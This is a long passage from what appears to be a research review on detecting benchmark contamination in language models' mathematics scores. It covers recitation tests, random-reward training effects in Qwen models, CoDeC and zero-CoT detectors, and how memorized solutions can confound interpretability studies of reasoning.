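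Llama-3.1-8B is a poor comparison for answers because it solved only 1.6% of MATH-500 in this set-up, even with the full text. A better comparison is the instruction-tuned version, which Meta trained further to follow requests. It solved 43.6% of the problems when given the full text, 15.0% when given 60% of the text and 7.4% when given 40%. Some of its correct answers on truncated problems may be lucky guesses, or the missing words may not have been essential. These results suggest that a model can score about 10% on truncated problems without remembering them, but not 41.2%.

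A benchmark can also be public for years and show little sign of memorization on this test. Minerva Math has been available since 2022, but when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each of its 272 problems, it reproduced the rest of only one.

The test depends heavily on wording. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen2.5-Math model the first 40% of problems from the MATH training set, which Alibaba is known to have used, and kept the best of 16 continuations. The overlap with the real ending, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.62 for the original problems and 0.27 for reworded versions. A model that had learned a problem from a paraphrase would probably do just as badly when given the original.

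### Gains from random rewards

In 2025 several groups, including Shao and colleagues, reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen models on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or wrong. The same training did little for Llama models. Wu and colleagues designed their tests to explain this result. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the higher scores must already have been in the model.

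Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In one run, each answer had a 50% chance of earning a reward, whether or not it was right. In another, the model earned a reward for matching an incorrect answer. Both kinds of reward noticeably raised its MATH-500 score but gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct no lasting gain.

Part of the improvement comes from format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that Alibaba had not yet trained to hold conversations, and using the chat template lowers its MATH-500 score from 72.2% to 50.6%. Training with random rewards mostly restores the score it could already reach without the template.

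Random rewards can affect a model because of clipping, a safeguard in the training method that limits how far a token's probability can move in one update, here to 20% either way. Training makes rewarded answers more probable and the others less so, and without clipping these changes should cancel out when rewards are random. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, which balance each other. At a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit ever takes effect. On balance, this makes tokens that were already likely more likely.

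Wu and colleagues argue that the training strengthens remembered answers in this way. They sampled 100 MATH-500 problems and found that, even before training, the model gave high probabilities to the numbers in its answers. This is weak evidence of memory, because a model that has written out a sound derivation will also give the final number a probability near 1. The same training would strengthen any other high-probability behavior, such as using a good method on a familiar kind of problem.

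### Invented arithmetic as a control

The rival explanation is that Qwen is simply better at mathematics than Llama, so that almost any training helps to bring its ability out. If so, random rewards should also work on problems that Qwen has never seen. Wu and colleagues wrote a program to generate such problems and called the result RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions that take from 1 to 20 steps to evaluate. There are 1,000 problems of each length. One of the five-step problems is:

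> 45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The answer is 8586.00036544592. A random expression like this is very unlikely to appear in Qwen's training data. Without training on these problems, and with the chat template, the Qwen2.5 models do gradually worse as the number of steps grows, as one would expect if they were calculating.

A model rarely gets every decimal right, so a reward for exact answers would almost never be paid. Wu and colleagues used a graded one. With a as the model's answer and b as the correct one, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

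> reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems. Correct rewards improved it steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random and incorrect rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step problems. Inverting the reward, so that good answers scored badly, made performance collapse.

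The result counts against the idea that any reward helps a strong model. But RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. It tests long, exact arithmetic, while contest problems mostly test the choice of a method, and its rewards are graded instead of all-or-nothing. Qwen might have confident, correct routines for contest problems and none for ten-step arithmetic. Random rewards would then help only on contest problems, even if Qwen had never seen MATH-500. Newly written contest problems of the same difficulty as MATH-500 would be a better control.

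The completion results distinguish memory from mathematical skill more clearly. A model that was only good at mathematics should restore old and new problems about equally well, but Qwen restores only old ones. This establishes that Qwen2.5 remembers much of MATH-500, but not that memory causes the gains from random rewards. Other researchers have since investigated that question by examining the model's internals.

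Qwen also appears to be stronger than Llama. On RandomCalculation, where memory can't help, Llama failed to beat the best of its 16 original attempts even when trained with correct rewards. So a high MATH-500 score from a Qwen2.5 model probably reflects both skill and memory, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Answers without written reasoning

Contamination is harder to detect in models that reason at length. Wang, Li and colleagues found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) that most existing detectors do little better than guessing on contaminated reasoning models.

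Written reasoning can make memorization hard to detect. Lan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on questions from the GSM8K training set, which Alibaba used in training, and on copies with new wording and numbers. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it scored 95.8% on the originals and 96.2% on the copies. Because it could solve both, the scores did not show that it had seen the originals before.

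Lan and colleagues therefore use what they call a zero-CoT test, which removes the chain of thought (CoT), the working that a model writes before its answer. For open models, they begin the reply with a phrase announcing the final answer, so the model has to answer immediately. They then compare results on the original questions with results on the altered copies. In one original question, a 12-inch stack of 6 books has 80 pages to the inch, so each book averages 160 pages. In the altered copy, a 15-inch stack of 5 notebooks has 90 pages to the inch, so each notebook averages 270 pages. A model that calculates without writing out its working should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorized the answer 160 should do better on the original.

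The table shows how often two models gave the correct answer immediately. Technical reports confirm that both had trained on the MATH and GSM8K training sets. GSM1K is a set of similar grade-school questions published after the models' training ended.

| Model | Questions | Original | Reworded, same numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | MATH training set | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
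| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | MATH training set | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | GSM8K training set | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | GSM1K | 23.3% | – | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | GSM1K | 16.0% | – | 18.3% |

The gap is large for known questions and absent for new ones, and most of it remains when the known questions are reworded. This test can therefore detect memory that the truncated-problem test would miss. Qwen also answered 31.3% of the renumbered MATH problems correctly without writing any steps, so an immediate correct answer does not prove recall, though some of these answers may be lucky guesses.

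Lan and colleagues convert the gap into a "contamination confidence". They first compute p, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the model had no real advantage on the originals. For values of p below about 0.37, the formula is:

> confidence = B ÷ (B + 1), where B = 1 ÷ (−e × p × ln p)

Above that, the confidence is 0.5, which means no evidence either way. A p of 0.05 gives 0.71, and a p of 0.01 gives 0.89. The confidence is an upper limit on the probability of contamination for someone who began with even odds. It rises with the number of questions, so a value near 1 may reflect a small advantage measured on a large set.

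As a further check, the team trained two models on material derived from half of a question set. The confidence was close to 1 for that half and between 0.50 and 0.64 for the other half.

The results for MATH-500 are less clear. A Qwen2.5-Math model immediately answered 34.0% of the original problems and 32.4% of the renumbered ones correctly, a difference of eight problems, which gives a confidence of only 0.52. But the average probability it assigned to the first token of the correct answer was 0.36 for the originals and 0.27 for the renumbered problems, which gives a confidence above 0.998. The model's answers alone show little sign of contamination, even though Qwen2.5-Math-7B can largely recite MATH-500.

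One possible reason is that the model has stored the problems and their solutions together as continuous text, so it could reach an answer by reproducing the solution but not give the answer directly. A model fine-tuned on traces learns to continue from a question into a long solution, so it may lack the direct link between question and answer that Zero-CoT truncation tests for. Lan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which can write long traces, but ran it with that mode switched off, so their results don't show how the test would perform on OpenThinker or s1-32B.

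### Adding an example from the same set

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes CoDeC ("contamination detection via context"), a method that doesn't require answers to the problems. It measures the probability a model assigns to the text of a problem, then measures it again with another problem from the same set placed in front. If the set is unfamiliar, the added example usually raises the probability because it shows the style and vocabulary to expect. If the set was in the training data, the example adds little and may disrupt the model's recall of the memorized text.

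> score = (number of problems that become less probable after the example) ÷ (number of problems)

Nearly all the training sets they tried scored above 80%, and nearly all the unseen sets scored below 60%. They consider scores in between ambiguous and recommend comparing several models on the same set.

On models with published training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen sets almost perfectly. This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the seen sets were mostly large collections such as Wikipedia, while the unseen ones were benchmarks, recent books and news. A result for Qwen2.5 is more convincing because both sets consist of GSM8K questions. Alibaba trained on the GSM8K training questions and removed material that overlapped with the test questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's CoDeC score was 100% on the training questions and 27% on the test questions.

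High scores don't prove that a model saw the particular problems being tested. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the questions left out of the fine-tuning also scored high. A high score on MATH-500 could likewise come from training on the similar problems in the MATH training set.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
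| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 6% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64% | 10% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 62% | 27% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2% | 3% | 4% |

For Qwen2.5, CoDeC and the truncated-problem test both show signs of contamination from AIME 2024 and MATH-500, but none from AIME 2025. However, Llama-3.1-8B had a CoDeC score of 62% on AIME 2025, even though Meta released the model in July 2024, seven months before the exam. Zawalski and colleagues found that about 100 examples give a stable score, and an AIME set has only 30, so a score of 62% on one set is not reliable evidence by itself. The sharp drop in score from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025 in both Qwen2.5 models is more persuasive.

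### Conflicting results for Llama

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, used CoDeC to check the datasets for an experiment on reasoning. On MATH, Qwen3-4B had a CoDeC score of 45.9%, three times that of Pythia-1.4B, an older model whose training data predates the benchmark. They took this as a sign that Qwen3-4B could solve much of the test by recall. Their table gives Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct an even higher score, 51.2%, which they don't discuss. By the same reasoning, that model is contaminated too. In the truncated-problem test, however, Llama-3.1-8B restored only 3.8% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text and appeared uncontaminated.

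The conflict is smaller than it seems. The two Llama models are different, and Zawalski and colleagues gave the larger one a score of 27% on MATH-500, which agrees with the completion result. The problems also differ. Senatorov and colleagues used 9,951 MATH problems, of which at most 5,000 can belong to the original test set. The rest are training problems, which developers are free to use. Zawalski and colleagues see no evidence of contamination in scores below 60%, and both 45.9% and 51.2% are below that limit. The verdict therefore depends on whether one applies their fixed limits or compares models with Pythia.

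The remaining difference is in what the tests measure. CoDeC can pick up general familiarity with MATH problems, while the truncated-problem test requires the model to reproduce the exact words. A model trained on thousands of similar problems could easily score high on CoDeC and low on the other test. Settling the question for Llama would require running both tests on the same model and the same problems.

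### Problems that the models had certainly seen

In most of these tests, nobody knows for certain which problems were in the training data. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks* (Mathis, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Wien, introduces MathCONTA, a set of 100 problems for which this is known. They range from simple word problems to AIME problems. Half of them, with full solutions, come word for word from OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages used to train four open models. The other half come from printed German textbooks, from Mathis, or from recent posts and contests.

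Mathis tried six families of detectors on individual problems. Some look for improbable tokens in the text, and others check how much a model's answers vary or whether the model can predict the next few tokens. Across the four models, the best detector was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference was not statistically significant, and combining the detectors didn't help.

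Seeing problems in training did little to raise the models' scores. They solved 28% of the problems they had seen and 20% of the new ones, a difference that was also not significant. They solved none of the twenty AIME problems, although they had trained on ten of them with complete solutions and could have solved those ten by reproducing the text.

These problems may have appeared only a few times in the training data, whereas copies of MATH-500 are widespread on the web. That could explain why Qwen2.5 can recite so much of MATH-500 while these models show so little memory of MathCONTA. The study is small, with 30 problems held back for the final test. It includes no reasoning models and doesn't cover the truncated-problem test, CoDeC or zero-CoT truncation. Mathis's closest detector to the truncated-problem test, which checks predictions of one to seven tokens, scored 53%.

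### What a negative result can establish

Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen3, the next generation, both as base models and in the finished versions that Alibaba made from them by further training. The table gives the share of problems restored from the first 60%:

| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0% | 41.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 48.2% | 33.3% |
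| Qwen3-14B | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |

The finished Qwen3-8B was built from its base model, so it has had at least the same exposure, yet on these figures it looks about as clean as Llama-3.1-8B. Further training may have weakened the memory, or it may only have taught the model to reply to a text instead of continuing it. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The CoDeC scores fall similarly. Qwen2.5-14B scored 71% on MATH-500 and 64% on AIME 2024, while the model DeepSeek distilled from it using R1's traces scored 36% and 11%. Taken alone, the distilled model's scores would suggest that neither test was in its training data.

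The prompt format can change the results of these tests. Given the first 40% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 41.2% of them correctly without the chat template and 10.0% with it. CoDeC is also sensitive to format. Senatorov and colleagues kept the GSM8K word problems the same but added new definitions of the four arithmetic operations. Falcon3-3B-Instruct's CoDeC score was 78.1% on the original and 0% on the new version, and all the other models also scored 0% on the new version. The most likely reason is that the definitions are similar across problems, so an example always makes the next text easier to predict.

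A negative result is therefore only weak evidence against exposure, which only a release date or a search of the full training data can rule out, but it is some evidence against recall. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the rest of 19 of the 500, so verbatim memory is unlikely to explain much of its performance on MATH-500 under similar prompts. This conclusion is stronger if the same model can complete problems it is known to have seen when given the same test.

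It would make sense to test stimulus problems for OpenThinker3-7B on Qwen2.5-7B as well, since the base model may still recite problems that the fine-tuned model does not. Any problem whose wording either model can complete is a poor choice for showing that activations reflect computation. Problems that neither can complete are safer, but a model may still have memorized the answer or the solution plan without the wording.

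## How recalled solutions can pass for computation in activation studies

Researchers who record a reasoning model's activations often want to show that the model works out its answers. The argument usually runs like this:

1. The model solves the stimulus problems.
2. Some measurement of its activations tracks the correct steps or the correct answer.
3. Therefore the activations carry out the computation.

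*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) contains an example of the second step. It compares activations from successful and failed attempts at AIME problems along a direction learned by a probe. The two groups diverge in the middle and later stages, which the paper interprets as a sign that correct and incorrect reasoning have distinct activation patterns.

### The missing premise

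The conclusion also requires that a model recalling a stored solution would have produced a different measurement. In the AIME example, it might have produced the same one. If the model remembers some of the problems, its successful attempts will include those, and a probe that detects familiarity will separate them from the failures.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this premise:

> odds of computation after the measurement = odds before × P(measurement if computing) ÷ P(measurement if recalling)

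Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that a model computed an answer rather than recalled it, and an activation result has a 90% chance of appearing if the model computed the answer and an 80% chance if it recalled it. Observing the result changes the odds to 1.125 to 1, so the probability of computation rises only from 50% to 53%.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that contamination can make a reasoning test measure something weaker than reasoning. A model that has seen three problems like those in GSM8K may have to reason through a fourth, but a model that has seen 10,000 may only need to complete a familiar pattern to solve the next. They distinguish this from memorization, a term they use only for nearly word-for-word reproduction. A model that fails every recitation test can therefore still be following a stored plan.

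### Probes that predict correctness

Computation and recall both predict that a probe can distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones, because a model that computes should succeed on problems that are easy for it, and a model that recalls should succeed on problems it has seen. Changing the numbers in a problem would help separate the two explanations. The renumbered problem still looks familiar, so a probe that detects familiarity should still predict success even when the model gives the old answer, which is now wrong.

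A model's activations can predict whether it will answer correctly before it has written any steps. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations after a model had read a question but before it began to reply. Probes trained on trivia questions also predicted success on other factual questions, but generalized poorly to mathematics.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations carry information about its own correctness that another model's activations lack. They trained probes to predict whether a model such as Qwen2.5-7B would solve a problem, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. On MATH, the other model's activations worked about as well. This held even on problems that only one of the two models solved, so the models' tendency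 to succeed and fail on the same problems doesn't fully explain the result.

Much of the signal comes from the wording of a problem. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each MATH question to its nouns and named entities, the probes kept 75.6% of their advantage over guessing. Words such as "eigenvalue" probably reveal the topic and therefore the difficulty. On GSM1K, the newer set of grade-school problems, the probes did no better than chance after the same reduction.

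On factual questions, a model's own activations had a small advantage where the models disagreed. The advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth, which the team considers consistent with retrieval from memory. The lack of such an advantage in mathematics doesn't distinguish recall from computation, because either should have produced one. The probes most likely detect what kind of problem the model is facing, so they don't show how it reaches the answer.

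### Answers decoded from early layers

Other studies try to read the answer itself from the activations. A trained probe can mislead here because it may compute the answer on its own. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could recover the correct result of a sum even when the model got it wrong. The activations may have held that result, but it is also possible that they held only the two numbers and the probe had learned to add them. A probe can also find information that the model never uses, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes.

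The logit lens avoids the first problem. A model normally converts the activations of its last layer into a probability for each possible next token, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer. Because it involves no training, it detects only information that is already in the activations, according to *Reason to Rote* (2025).

A recalled answer should appear in early layers and stay there, while a computed one should form more gradually. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a pattern of this kind in *LogitTrace*. They had each model answer immediately and tracked the probabilities of the ten digits from layer to layer. Their "contaminated" problems came from MATH-500 and from AIME papers up to 2024, and the model could complete the text of each one exactly. The "clean" ones came from AIME 2025, Minerva Math and LiveMathBench. Preferences for a digit tended to settle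 earlier on the contaminated problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a classifier trained on these patterns flagged 89.4% of the contaminated problems and 5.6% of the clean ones.

The two groups come from different sources, so they may also differ in difficulty, and an easy calculation could settle early too. The classifier flagged 94.9% of the mathematics questions in MMLU, and the model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on those than on the rest. That would make sense whether the classifier detects familiar problems or easy ones.

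In a second experiment, He, Zhao and colleagues controlled for difficulty by using the same problems before and after exposure. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a set of target problems for 32 passes. In the strongest version, the share of problems that the model could complete exactly rose from 17.8% to 78.5%, and the share that the classifier flagged rose from 2.2% to 45.1%. Exposure can therefore make answers settle earlier. But the classifier did not flag at least 33% of the problems even though the model could complete them, so a gradual build-up doesn't rule out memory.

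A more direct test is to change the problem and see whether the early answer changes with it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses this test for answers that appear before any written reasoning.

Some examples that the *LogitTrace* paper presents as possible memorization pass this test. The original problem is to find the smallest rotation that maps a regular pentagon onto itself, and the model answers 72 degrees. It answers 60 for a hexagon and 80 for an impossible polygon with 4.5 sides. Each answer is 360 divided by the number of sides, so the model may have remembered the rule, but it applied it to the number given in each problem.

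### Changes in output when activations are swapped

Activation patching tests cause and effect by copying some activations from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another and checking whether the output changes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, did this with three models DeepSeek distilled from R1. In one pair of prompts, the first asked whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, and the second asked the same about a hexagon. Swapping the activations of the deciding token in the trace moved the output at most about halfway from one answer to the other.

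The swap's effect on the final answer is good evidence that the answer depends on the trace. If the model had fixed its answer before writing the trace, the swap should have had little effect. But this doesn't show whether the model computed the content of the trace or recalled it. A model retrieves the number of sides of a pentagon from memory, and the swap still changes the answer. A recited derivation could affect the final answer in the same way.

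*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses patching to copy activations from a reasoning trace into a run in which the model answers directly. On average, 17% of the copied states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The useful information in those states could be an intermediate result or a stored answer.

Swapping an intermediate quantity would be more informative. The earlier problem asked how many numbers below 200 are divisible by 6 but not by 4. The model finds 33 multiples of 6, subtracts the 16 that are also multiples of 4, and gets 17. For numbers below 300, the subtraction is 49 − 24 = 25. If a researcher replaces the activations for 16 in the first run with those for 24 from the second, a model that computes the answer should now give 33 − 24 = 9, while one that recalls it should still give 17. Since 9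 is not the answer to either problem, the model could hardly have remembered it or copied it from the other run.

Researchers can also compare a model's results on old and new problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) does this for a proposed recall circuit in Qwen2.5-Math, and reports that interfering with certain layers affects accuracy on leaked problems but not on LiveMathBench.

### Features that are active on reasoning text

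Individual activations are often hard to interpret because each can play a part in many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a long list of activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary:

> **x** ≈ **Wz** + **b**

Here **x** is the list of activations, each column of **W** is one feature, **z** gives each feature's strength, and **b** is a constant. Nearly all the strengths are zero. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct **x** as closely as possible, and in the common Top-K version it keeps only the K largest strengths. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the text on which it is most active.

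Many studies look for "reasoning features" by finding those that are much more active on reasoning traces than on other text. Such features should exist whether the model recalls solutions or computes them, because a recited solution contains the same "therefore" and "wait" as one that the model works out. Suppressing a feature and measuring accuracy on both new and known problems would help distinguish the two. Accuracy should fall on new problems if the feature takes part in computation, but only on known ones if it takes part only in recall.

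The features may not even track reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, taking the 100 features in each that differed most between reasoning traces and ordinary web text. They then added a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature to the ordinary text. This raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination and counting small effects. In the combinations reported in the main text, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

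The team used Gemini 3 Pro to help examine 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, Gemini generated a hypothesis about what activated it, non-reasoning text that should activate it, and paraphrases of reasoning text that should no longer activate it. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

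The criteria are strict, since a feature has to withstand up to ten rounds of attempts to make it respond wrongly. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features, in which case no single feature would meet them. But a feature that responds to "We are given" will be active whether the model computes the solution, recalls it or reads it.

### Reading a supplied trace

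Many experiments feed the model a finished trace, often from a teacher model, instead of letting it write its own solution, and record the activations at each token. This is convenient because every model then processes the same text. But the model may then be reading the steps from the trace rather than computing or recalling them.

Suppose the trace given to the model contains "33 − 16 = 17, so the answer is 17. Let me check." A probe that finds 17 in the activations during the check may only be detecting a number the model has just read. Reasoning models often state an answer and then verify it, so an answer decoded halfway through a trace may already be in the text. Recording the activations just before the first 17 avoids this problem, although the model could still be either computing or recalling the number.

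A deliberate error in the trace can help show whether the model is reading an answer from the text. If the trace contains 33 − 16 = 18, later activations that encode 18 suggest that the model read the answer there, while activations that encode 17 suggest that it produced the answer itself. Changing the numbers in the problem can then help show whether it recalled that answer from memory.

Ma and colleagues tested an extreme case of a model reading a trace. They cut mathematical traces from s1K-1.1 into 64-token pieces, many of which must have lacked the question, so the model had no complete problem to solve. This suits their purpose of finding what makes the features active, but activity here can't be evidence that a model is solving the problem.

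A model's input also includes the text it has already generated. On MATH-500, Zhang and colleagues found attention heads (the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier tokens) whose attention moved through the trace in order as the model wrote its final answer. Activations recorded during the final answer may therefore mostly reflect a solution the model found earlier.

### DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on DeepMath-103K

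These questions arise together in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, in which Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on traces from R1. They compared a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before writing its solution, with a no-thinking mode, in which they keep the thinking section empty and the model writes its solution directly.

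They recorded activations at layer 13 on DeepMath-103K and trained a separate autoencoder for each mode, each with 65,536 features. They then examined the most active features on easy test problems (AMC 2023), medium ones (AIME 2024 and AIME 2025), and hard ones (503 problems from OlympiadBench).

In thinking mode, one feature was most active around calculations and phrases of self-correction such as "Wait, let's see". It accounted for 82% of the 100 strongest activations on easy problems and all 100 on hard ones. In no-thinking mode, the leading feature responded mainly to mathematical typesetting, and its share rose from 37% on easy problems to 100% on hard ones. The team concludes that the model follows a stable path in thinking mode regardless of difficulty, while in no-thinking mode it adapts to the problem and relies on pattern matching and retrieval.

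The DeepMath-103K team removed matches to AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench from its corpus, so this study's autoencoders probably did not learn their features from those test problems. But the filtering did not affect what the model had already memorized, since DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, about three months before the corpus came out. Wu and colleagues found that its base model can reproduce many AMC problems and some from AIME 2024. The model may also have been trained on problems that remain in DeepMath-103K, since many come from public websites.

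Cheng and colleagues report no test of exposure. They also don't report accuracy, so they don't support even the first step of the usual argument, that the model solves the problems. They measure the wording, length and typesetting of the output, and whether the model puts a final answer in a box.

Exposure could also explain part of the contrast between difficulty levels. The base model has memorized the AMC better than the AIME, and in the DeepMath audit, the raw pool contained a much smaller share of OlympiadBench than of AMC 2023 or AIME 2024. The harder problems are therefore probably also less familiar, so a feature pattern that changes with difficulty could be changing with familiarity. Analyzing the two AIME exams separately would be a first check, since the model was released before AIME 2025. Each exam has 30 problems, so only a large difference would be convincing.

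The paper doesn't specify whether the team trained the autoencoder for thinking mode using the R1 traces in DeepMath-103K or traces the distilled model generated itself. If the team used R1's traces, the features describe how the distilled model processes R1's text rather than how it generates its own.

This doubt applies less to the suppression experiments because the team intervened while the model was generating. Suppressing one highly active feature made the output 454% longer, and the model no longer boxed any answers. So the feature matters for producing an orderly solution. But reciting a solution also requires orderly writing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the feature does any mathematics.

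The team may be partly right that no-thinking mode relies on retrieval, and earlier exposure to the questions could be the reason. Lan and colleagues found that the advantage on contaminated questions grows as they remove more of the reasoning, so memory should matter more when the model can't think first. But in no-thinking mode, the model can still calculate while writing its solution. Testing both modes on problems with changed numbers would show how much of the performance comes from stored answers.

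### Claims that need unseen problems

One objection is that a model may not recall the solution to a problem it has trained on. Mathis's models solved none of the AIME problems they had certainly trained on. A study that uses familiar problems may therefore be right that its model computes the answers. Contamination removes part of the support for that conclusion, but a test on versions of the problems with different numbers can restore it.

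Retrieval is also a process in the network, so a researcher who traces how a model finds a stored solution has discovered a real mechanism. But it matters whether that mechanism is labeled retrieval or computation, because the two labels lead to different predictions about problems with new numbers.

Some claims don't depend on whether the model recalled the answer or computed it. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained very small autoencoders on sentences from models' traces to sort the sentences into kinds of reasoning step. A step in which the model backtracks is still backtracking even if the model has seen the problem before. But a model that remembers the problem may make fewer false starts, and so backtrack less often.

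| Claim | If the model may have seen the problems |
|---|---|
| The model backtracks at these points | Stands for these traces, but the frequency may differ on new problems |
| The final answer depends on this part of the trace | Stands, whether the model recalled or computed that part |
| The activations at this layer contain the answer | Stands, provided that the probe does not compute the answer itself |
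| The model works out the answer at this layer | Needs unseen or renumbered problems |
| This feature carries out a reasoning step | Needs unseen problems and a test with changed wording |

Venhoff and colleagues also built hybrids in which a base model writes the text and a reasoning model trained from it determines when to push the base model towards a certain kind of step. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% when it was distilled from R1. The team infers that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

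The paper argues that a hybrid "cannot succeed by memorizing outputs" because it uses only 5 to 15 kinds of push and applies them to a small share of tokens. This is convincing evidence that the pushes don't store hundreds of answers, but the base model could still have memorized them. Most of the base models are versions of Qwen2.5, and two of the three tests come from MATH. A few pushes might be enough to trigger a memorized solution, much as random rewards raised Qwen's score without conveying any mathematics.

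The comparison between training methods is more reliable. At 32 billion parameters, both kinds of reasoning model start from Qwen2.5-32B. On MATH-500, the hybrid recovered 59.8% of the gap for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 14.8% for the distilled model. What the shared base model memorized can't by itself explain that difference. The two reasoning models may still differ in how much of MATH-500 they saw in later training, since the reinforcement-learning model comes from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, whose training data had the most matches to MATH-500 in both audits. Repeating the comparison on problems newer than all the models would remove that doubt.

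## A search for the recall circuit in Qwen2.5-Math

Qwen2.5-Math-7B can recite many MATH-500 problems, and training it with random or wrong rewards raises its score on them. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues examine the network's internals and propose that this training switches on the retrieval of stored answers. On their account, layers 18 to 20 of the model's 28 (the "functional anchor") trigger the retrieval, and the layers from 21 onwards (the "structural adapters") adapt to it.

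The study compares the original model with a version trained on spurious rewards, following *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

### Labelling items as leaked

Without access to Qwen's training data, Yan and colleagues label items by the model's behavior. They call an item "leakage" if the model answers it incorrectly before the training and correctly afterward, and "stable" if it answers correctly both times. In one experiment, 128 of the 500 MATH-500 problems count as leakage.

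A model can start to solve a problem it used to get wrong without having stored the answer. Shao and colleagues found that the share of answers in which Qwen reasons by writing code, which it can't run, rose from 65% to over 90% during such training. If code suits some problems better, the model will start to get them right. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, show that training on random rewards makes a model's output more deterministic. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models, and argue that contamination alone can't explain them. The Llama result is stronger evidence for this, because QwQ is itself a Qwen model. A survey of this dispute, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), lists code-style reasoning, contamination and general model strength as competing explanations and leaves the question open.

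Some failures have nothing to do with mathematics. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) describes a problem on which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeated the fragment "legitim" until it ran out of space. Adjusting the model's activations, without any training, led it to write some code and give the correct answer, 64. A training run that fixed the same fault would produce a "leakage" item.

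The clearest problem with the label is that the rule also finds leakage items in LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model and so can't have been memorized. Yan and colleagues attribute the gains on these items to better formatting and to abilities the model already had, partly because it improves on the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards. That explanation is reasonable, but it must also apply to some of the MATH-500 items, and the label can't separate those from the remembered ones.

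Some evidence suggests that the MATH-500 group does contain remembered problems. Given truncated questions from this group, the trained model reproduced more of the missing text than the original did. The team reports the same for Minerva Math, which they also treat as contaminated. This is harder to accept, because the original model showed almost no sign of having memorized Minerva Math in Wu and colleagues' test.

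### Why the base model solves 78% of the items it got wrong

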